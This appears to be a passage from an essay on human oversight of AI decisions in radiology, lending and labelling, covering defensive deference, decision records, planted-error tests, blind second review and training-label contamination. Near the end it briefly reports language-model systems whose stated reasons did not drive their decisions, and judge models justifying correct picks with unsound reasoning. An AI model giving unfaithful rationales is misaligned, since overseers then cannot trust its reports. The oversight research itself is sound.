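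A malpractice trial has few of these features. It happens only because the outcome was bad, and lay jurors know little about reading scans. A radiologist who has heard about the mock-jury results can also guess that jurors will favour the AI's answer. Lerner and Tetlock's findings suggest that she will therefore agree with the AI more, whether or not she examines the scan more closely.

Judging radiologists by their process also has a weakness, because people can follow a procedure without thinking. A radiologist required to read every scan twice may only glance at it each time. A hospital could reduce this risk by asking experienced colleagues to review a random sample of the flags that radiologists dismissed, before anyone knows how the patients fared. Colleagues are better informed than jurors, and they would see correct dismissals as well as mistaken ones.

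### Agreeing with the AI to be safe

Fear of blame may lead radiologists to agree with AI flags they believe are wrong. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, looked for this in an experiment with chest X-rays. Radiologists read the same 90 images four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The AI's results were invented and included false flags on eight healthy patients.

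Without AI, the radiologists recommended unnecessary scans for these eight patients 51.4% of the time. The figure was 80.5% when they saw the false flags but believed nobody would keep the AI's results, and 86.0% when they believed the results would stay on file (p = 0.03). The researchers analysed only five radiologists, so each percentage is based on 40 decisions, and the 5.5-point gap between the last two figures amounts to about two decisions. The false flags had a much larger effect than the belief that the results would stay on file. But the radiologists knew they were in a study and could not be sued, so the record may matter more in practice.

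Defensive agreement can do serious harm. Assuming, as before, that one scan in ten shows a bleed, if the radiologists in the emergency study had accepted every flag, they would have found about one more bleed per thousand scans but wrongly reported bleeding in about 112 more patients. Some of those patients would have had strokes caused by clots, and a false report of bleeding could have kept them from getting the t-PA they needed. Others would have had an extra scan and some days of worry. Few of these patients would sue, so a radiologist who considers only her own legal risk has little reason to consider the harm to them.

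Hospitals could discourage defensive agreement by deleting the AI's output, but this would also destroy evidence that an injured patient or an auditor needs. Asking a colleague to look at a disputed scan is better when there is time. Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that good oversight depends on such relationships between professionals, and warns that an AI's apparent certainty may discourage people from seeking each other's advice. The hospital could also keep the AI's flag on record, with figures on how often its radiologists had been right to dismiss similar flags. This would give a jury some way to judge whether dismissing this one was reasonable.

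## Decision records that an auditor could test

A hospital that keeps its AI's flags must still decide what to record about the radiologist's response. Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), state staff can often satisfy the requirement for human review by signing a document or closing a ticket, as they would anyway, and a separate log of reviews is optional. Before releasing an AI's output, the reviewer should be able to say honestly, "I am responsible for this. If this is wrong, it's on me".

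That is reasonable for Oregon's example, a low-risk internal document in which someone has checked the names, dates and amounts. Oregon asks for more detailed review requirements and safeguards for higher-risk uses, but doesn't specify what the record of a single decision should contain. A signature shows that the reviewer has accepted the blame, which a loan officer can do without opening the file.

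### What a fuller record would hold

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021), Cobbe, Lee and Singh argue that organisations should keep records from every stage of an automated decision process, from commissioning the system and building the model to making decisions and investigating them afterwards. A bank may refuse a good borrower because it bought a model designed for a different kind of loan, and a record of the officer's click would not show that. Cobbe and colleagues also insist on recording what actually happens, since it often differs from the official procedure, and Uber lost its case in Amsterdam because it could describe only the procedure.

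They do not propose recording everything. Information should be relevant to the person asking, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, and an auditor given too much of it may not find what they need. They leave the format of the records open.

Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, proposes a format for a single decision. The record should answer ten questions:

- what someone claimed
- why the answer was not obvious
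- what evidence the decision-maker considered
- who decided
- which rule they applied, and how
- what they decided, and for how long it holds
- what the decision does not establish
- what must stay true for it to hold
- whether someone else could repeat it
- where and how to challenge it

Brandes defends each question by imagining a record without it. A reader of that record could not explain the decision, limit its use, repeat it or challenge it. For example, if a bank doesn't record what a refusal does not prove, another department may treat the refusal as proof that the applicant doesn't pay her debts. Brandes also points to later work by Norval, Cobbe and Singh, which extends reviewability to systems that span several organisations. OQ faced such a system in Germany, where the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated her score.

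An AI system can produce some of these answers itself. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial. A language model translates the trial's rules and the patient's notes into logical statements. A solver, which is a program that checks whether all the statements can be true together, then derives the decision. The output includes the derivation, the assumptions VERDICT made where the notes lacked information, and the smallest changes that would reverse the decision.

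The assumptions are especially useful because a clinician can see and correct them. When the researchers traced 59 cases in which VERDICT disagreed with a benchmark's answers, 31 came from how it had filled in missing information. But the language model can still misread the notes, and the solver will then draw valid conclusions from a false statement.

Proposals differ on when human reviewers should have to give written reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers document their reasons whether they agree or disagree with the AI. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, would require reasons only for the gravest decisions by US government agencies. For the rest, agencies would audit officials' responses at random and monitor how often they override the AI. Each agency would also keep a "Model and System Dossier" covering the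 system's purpose, tests, changes and human reviewers, including whether those reviewers use their discretion in practice.

Caputo's division is more realistic, given how quickly compulsory reasons became "CCCC" in Riyadh. The weak part is its use of the override rate. Caputo treats an official who never overrides the system as evidence that nobody is really reviewing. A rate of zero is a good reason to test a reviewer, but it doesn't prove that she has stopped checking, because if a system is right 999 times in 1,000, even a perfect reviewer has about a 61% chance of finding no errors in 500 cases.

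### One loan decision, recorded twice

The bank's model recommended declining the earlier loan applicant, whose heavy debts and missed payment put her risk of default at 30%, above the 20% limit. The officer agreed, and a bare log would read:

*Application 20418. Model inputs and score stored. Recommendation: decline. Officer 311: accepted. 10:42.*

A fuller record of the same decision might add the following.

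| Added field | Entry | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | Decline, entered at 10:38, before the recommendation appeared | Whether the AI changed her mind |
| Documents opened | Credit report, two payslips | Whether she had opened the evidence she cites |
| Versions | Model 3.2; policy: decline above 20% | Whether the same inputs give the same recommendation |
| Stated reason | "Debt payments take 45% of income; missed a payment in March" | Whether the payslips and credit report support it |
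| Source of the wording | Typed at 10:38, not pre-filled | Whether she copied it from the system |
| Assumption | The missed payment is hers; matched by name only | Whether the date of birth matches too |
| What would reverse it | No missed payment: risk falls to 16% | Whether the model approves her without that entry |
| Limits | This application only | Whether anyone used the refusal for another purpose |
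| Challenge | Proof of identity or payment to the appeals desk | Whether the desk received and answered a complaint |

Suppose the missed payment belongs to another customer with the same name. With the bare log, an auditor would have to work out which of the model's inputs mattered and then suspect a mix-up. With the fuller record, the auditor can see which assumption failed and that it decided the outcome, and so can prove that the officer was wrong. Software can fill in most of the added fields, leaving the officer to enter a first answer, a reason and an assumption.

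### Complete records that are false

Brandes tested how much of this a computer can verify. A standard format check accepted a record that left blank all 19 fields meant to answer the ten questions. Stricter checks rejected the blanks but passed a record that falsely described a split vote as unanimous. No check that reads only the record could have caught the lie, because a true record could contain the same words. An auditor would need a second record that the decision-maker does not control. In the loan example, this could be the bank's log of which files the officer opened.

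Real records often contain less information than their forms suggest. EU law requires online platforms to give reasons when they restrict users' content, and a public database collects these statements. Brandes used a language model to grade 25 of them, each from a different platform, and then checked its grades. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule. One platform had filled the compulsory field for facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". The sample is small and mostly from one day, but an auditor can easily find this sort of text by searching many records for identical wording.

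People also change records later. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 people who build, manage or use algorithmic systems, and 23 reported that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. One described colleagues altering data in bulk to meet their targets and changing it back after the audit. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes a design that would expose such changes. Each entry contains a code calculated from the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain, but this doesn't reveal entries that were false when first written.

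### Testing a reason by changing the case

An auditor can compare a reason with the case file, as Slight and colleagues did when they searched patients' charts for the monitoring that doctors had promised. But a true reason may still have played no part in the decision. With an AI, the auditor can also test this by changing the fact it cites and running the case again. If a system rejects a patient because her kidney function is too low, it should accept her once the notes show a normal result, provided nothing else rules her out.

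The VERDICT researchers tested several systems that rely on language models alone by removing the obstacles each system had stated. The systems changed their decision in only 27% to 65% of cases, depending on the system. Some of these failures may come from flaws in the test, since a clinician judged only about 80% of a sample of the altered records valid. Meeting the conditions that VERDICT itself states always reverses its decision, but only within its logical version of the case.

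Auditors cannot retest a person so easily, because the loan officer may remember the applicant. The auditors could change the name, remove the missed payment and put the file back in her queue months later. If she still declines and cites the debts alone, the missed payment probably wasn't decisive. One case proves little, since people are inconsistent, but a pattern across 20 cases would be informative.

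### Inserting errors with known answers

An employer can also insert cases with known answers, as airports do with fictional threats, to test reviewers without asking for their reasons. The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, suggests "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to check that a reviewer's input is meaningful.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgement in science, describes how to build a fair test case. Experts independently establish the right answer and keep a verified copy, then introduce exactly one error. In a loan file, they might enter the same debt twice, so that the model wrongly recommends declining the loan. A reviewer would pass only if she rejected the recommendation and pointed to the duplicate debt. Someone who overrides recommendations at random could rarely do both.

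Suppose the bank inserts 20 such errors and sets a pass mark of 13. If a reviewer catches each error with probability *p*, independently of the others, her chance of catching exactly *k* of them is

C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*),

where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 20. Adding the results for *k* from 13 to 20 gives her chance of passing.

| Share of errors she catches | Average number caught | Chance of passing |
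|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 97% |
| 60% | 12 | 42% |
| 50% | 10 | 13% |
| 44% | 8.8 | 5% |
| 40% | 8 | 2% |

The test distinguishes good reviewers from poor ones well, but gives little information about those in between. Reviewer B, who caught half of the AI's errors and rejected nothing correct, would usually fail, even though her work halved the number of wrong decisions. Good reviewers may also fail if they take the test repeatedly. Someone who detects 80% of errors and takes the test every month has about a 32% chance of failing at least once in a year, so a single failure should lead to another test before anyone disciplines her.

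The 44% in the table is the share of planted errors that experts caught in *EduPanel* (2026) when they checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They also objected to 10% of the correct ratings. If a test includes no correct cases, a reviewer who doesn't have to identify each fault could pass by rejecting everything.

*Known Good, Known Bad* also compares an AI's answers under neutral instructions with its answers when explicitly asked for an audit. A bank could make the same comparison with its officers. If an officer finds 16 of 20 errors when told to audit the files but only 8 of 20 in ordinary work, more training would probably not help much. She can find the errors but isn't looking for them, perhaps because she has too many files.

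The test covers only the errors its designers thought of, and real errors may be subtler. The bank must also remove inserted cases before they affect anyone, because a test that altered a real customer's file could cause the kind of harm it was meant to prevent.

### A second reviewer who sees neither answer

Real errors require a different test, a blind second review in which another officer decides the same case without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first officer's decision.

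Two reviewers can help estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose two officers separately examine the same few hundred files, and senior staff confirm the errors they report. The first officer finds 40 errors. The second finds 30, including 24 of the first officer's 40, or 60%. If she found 60% of all errors, her 30 imply a total of 50. Together they found 46, so about four remain.

This estimate assumes that the officers' misses are unrelated. But some errors are hard for everyone to spot, so both officers will tend to find the same easy ones, and the true number missed will be higher than the estimate. One advantage of inserting errors is that someone knows the total. A second review also doubles the work, so most organisations could do it only for a random sample and for the decisions with the worst consequences.

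### When approvals become training data

Developers often use reviewers' decisions as labels, the answers a model learns from. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which an AI suggests labels for thousands of documents and people correct them. The errors people miss end up in the data used to train later systems.

Take 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong. The developer treats an accepted recommendation as correct and reverses a rejected one.

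| Reviewer | Errors accepted | Correct recommendations rejected | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Catches 80%, no false alarms | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Catches 44%, with 10% false alarms | 56 | 90 | 146 |

Suppose a tenth of a model's answers are wrong and a reviewer accepts them all. The mistakes are then labelled as correct answers. If the developer measures accuracy with the same labels, the model scores 100%, and the data contain no sign of the errors. Retraining on those labels may not make the model worse immediately, but it can't correct these errors.

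The last row uses the detection rates from *EduPanel*, whose experts rated the AI's work and did not produce training labels. Reviewers with those rates would make the labels worse than no review would, because correct recommendations are so much more common than wrong ones. They would improve the labels only if the AI were wrong more than about 19% of the time.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns that errors may compound from one generation of models to the next, and that people paid to label data sometimes pass the work to another AI. A developer can avoid much of this by treating an acceptance as missing data when the reviewer didn't examine the recommendation, and training on blind second reviews instead.

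### Training on reasons as well as choices

A choice alone is weak evidence of what the person valued. If someone prefers a slow robot movement that avoids a hot stove to a fast one that passes over it, the robot may learn that people prefer slow movements. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) supplements the choice with the person's explanation in ordinary language, so that the model relies less on features that merely accompany the real reason.

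The gains from adding reasons are promising, but other methods can sometimes produce similar ones. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three people compared the behaviour of trained systems without knowing which method had produced it. In one setting, adding reasons raised the preference score from 33% to 65%. But regularisation, a mathematical constraint on what the model learns, reached 68% without reasons. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that detailed feedback can improve oversight but takes people more time and effort to provide.

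A model that judges other models' answers can also learn to pick the better answer but justify the choice with unsound reasoning, which *R-Align* (2026) calls "spurious correctness". Training on reviewers' reasons could add to the problem if reviewers took those reasons from the AI. Most of the farm analysts repeated at least one of the AI agent's arguments, so a developer who trained the agent on their explanations would be teaching it its own arguments as if they were independent human judgement.

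### What fuller records cost

If an officer needs two minutes to write a reason and an assumption, doing so for 1,000 decisions takes about 33 hours, and for a random tenth of them just over three. The bank should tell officers that it may select any decision, but not which ones it will select. It should ask for the reason and assumption immediately after the officer clicks to enter the decision, because an officer asked the next day might reconstruct her reasons from the file.

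Requirements to give reasons can also accumulate until they obstruct the work. Caputo cites a revision of the US air quality standard for fine particles, which took three years to change one number and produced a 200-page preamble. Caputo proposes auditing the AI system thoroughly once and relying on that audit for many decisions. The proposal fails by its own standard if the cost of auditing grows as fast as the complexity of the systems.

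More detailed records put the privacy of applicants and staff at risk. A free-text reason may mention a divorce or an illness, and Cobbe and colleagues warn that police or intelligence agencies may take an interest in such records. Logs of opened files and missed test cases are a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers may reuse them to judge performance. Reviewers would then have reason to focus on spotting planted errors and to open documents without reading them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or retraining, which gives staff less reason to game the test.

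People sometimes welcome record-keeping. In the survey by Chappidi and colleagues, 58 people said record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of them considered the changes positive. Some said staff had become more careful.

The easiest way for an officer to meet a demand for better reasons is to have an AI write them. The text would probably be specific, fluent and consistent with the file, so it could pass every comparison described here even if the officer had not read it. The bank could log whether she typed or pasted the text, but the log would not show whether she had retyped it from another screen. An auditor who suspects this could open five of her recent files with her and ask what would have changed each decision.
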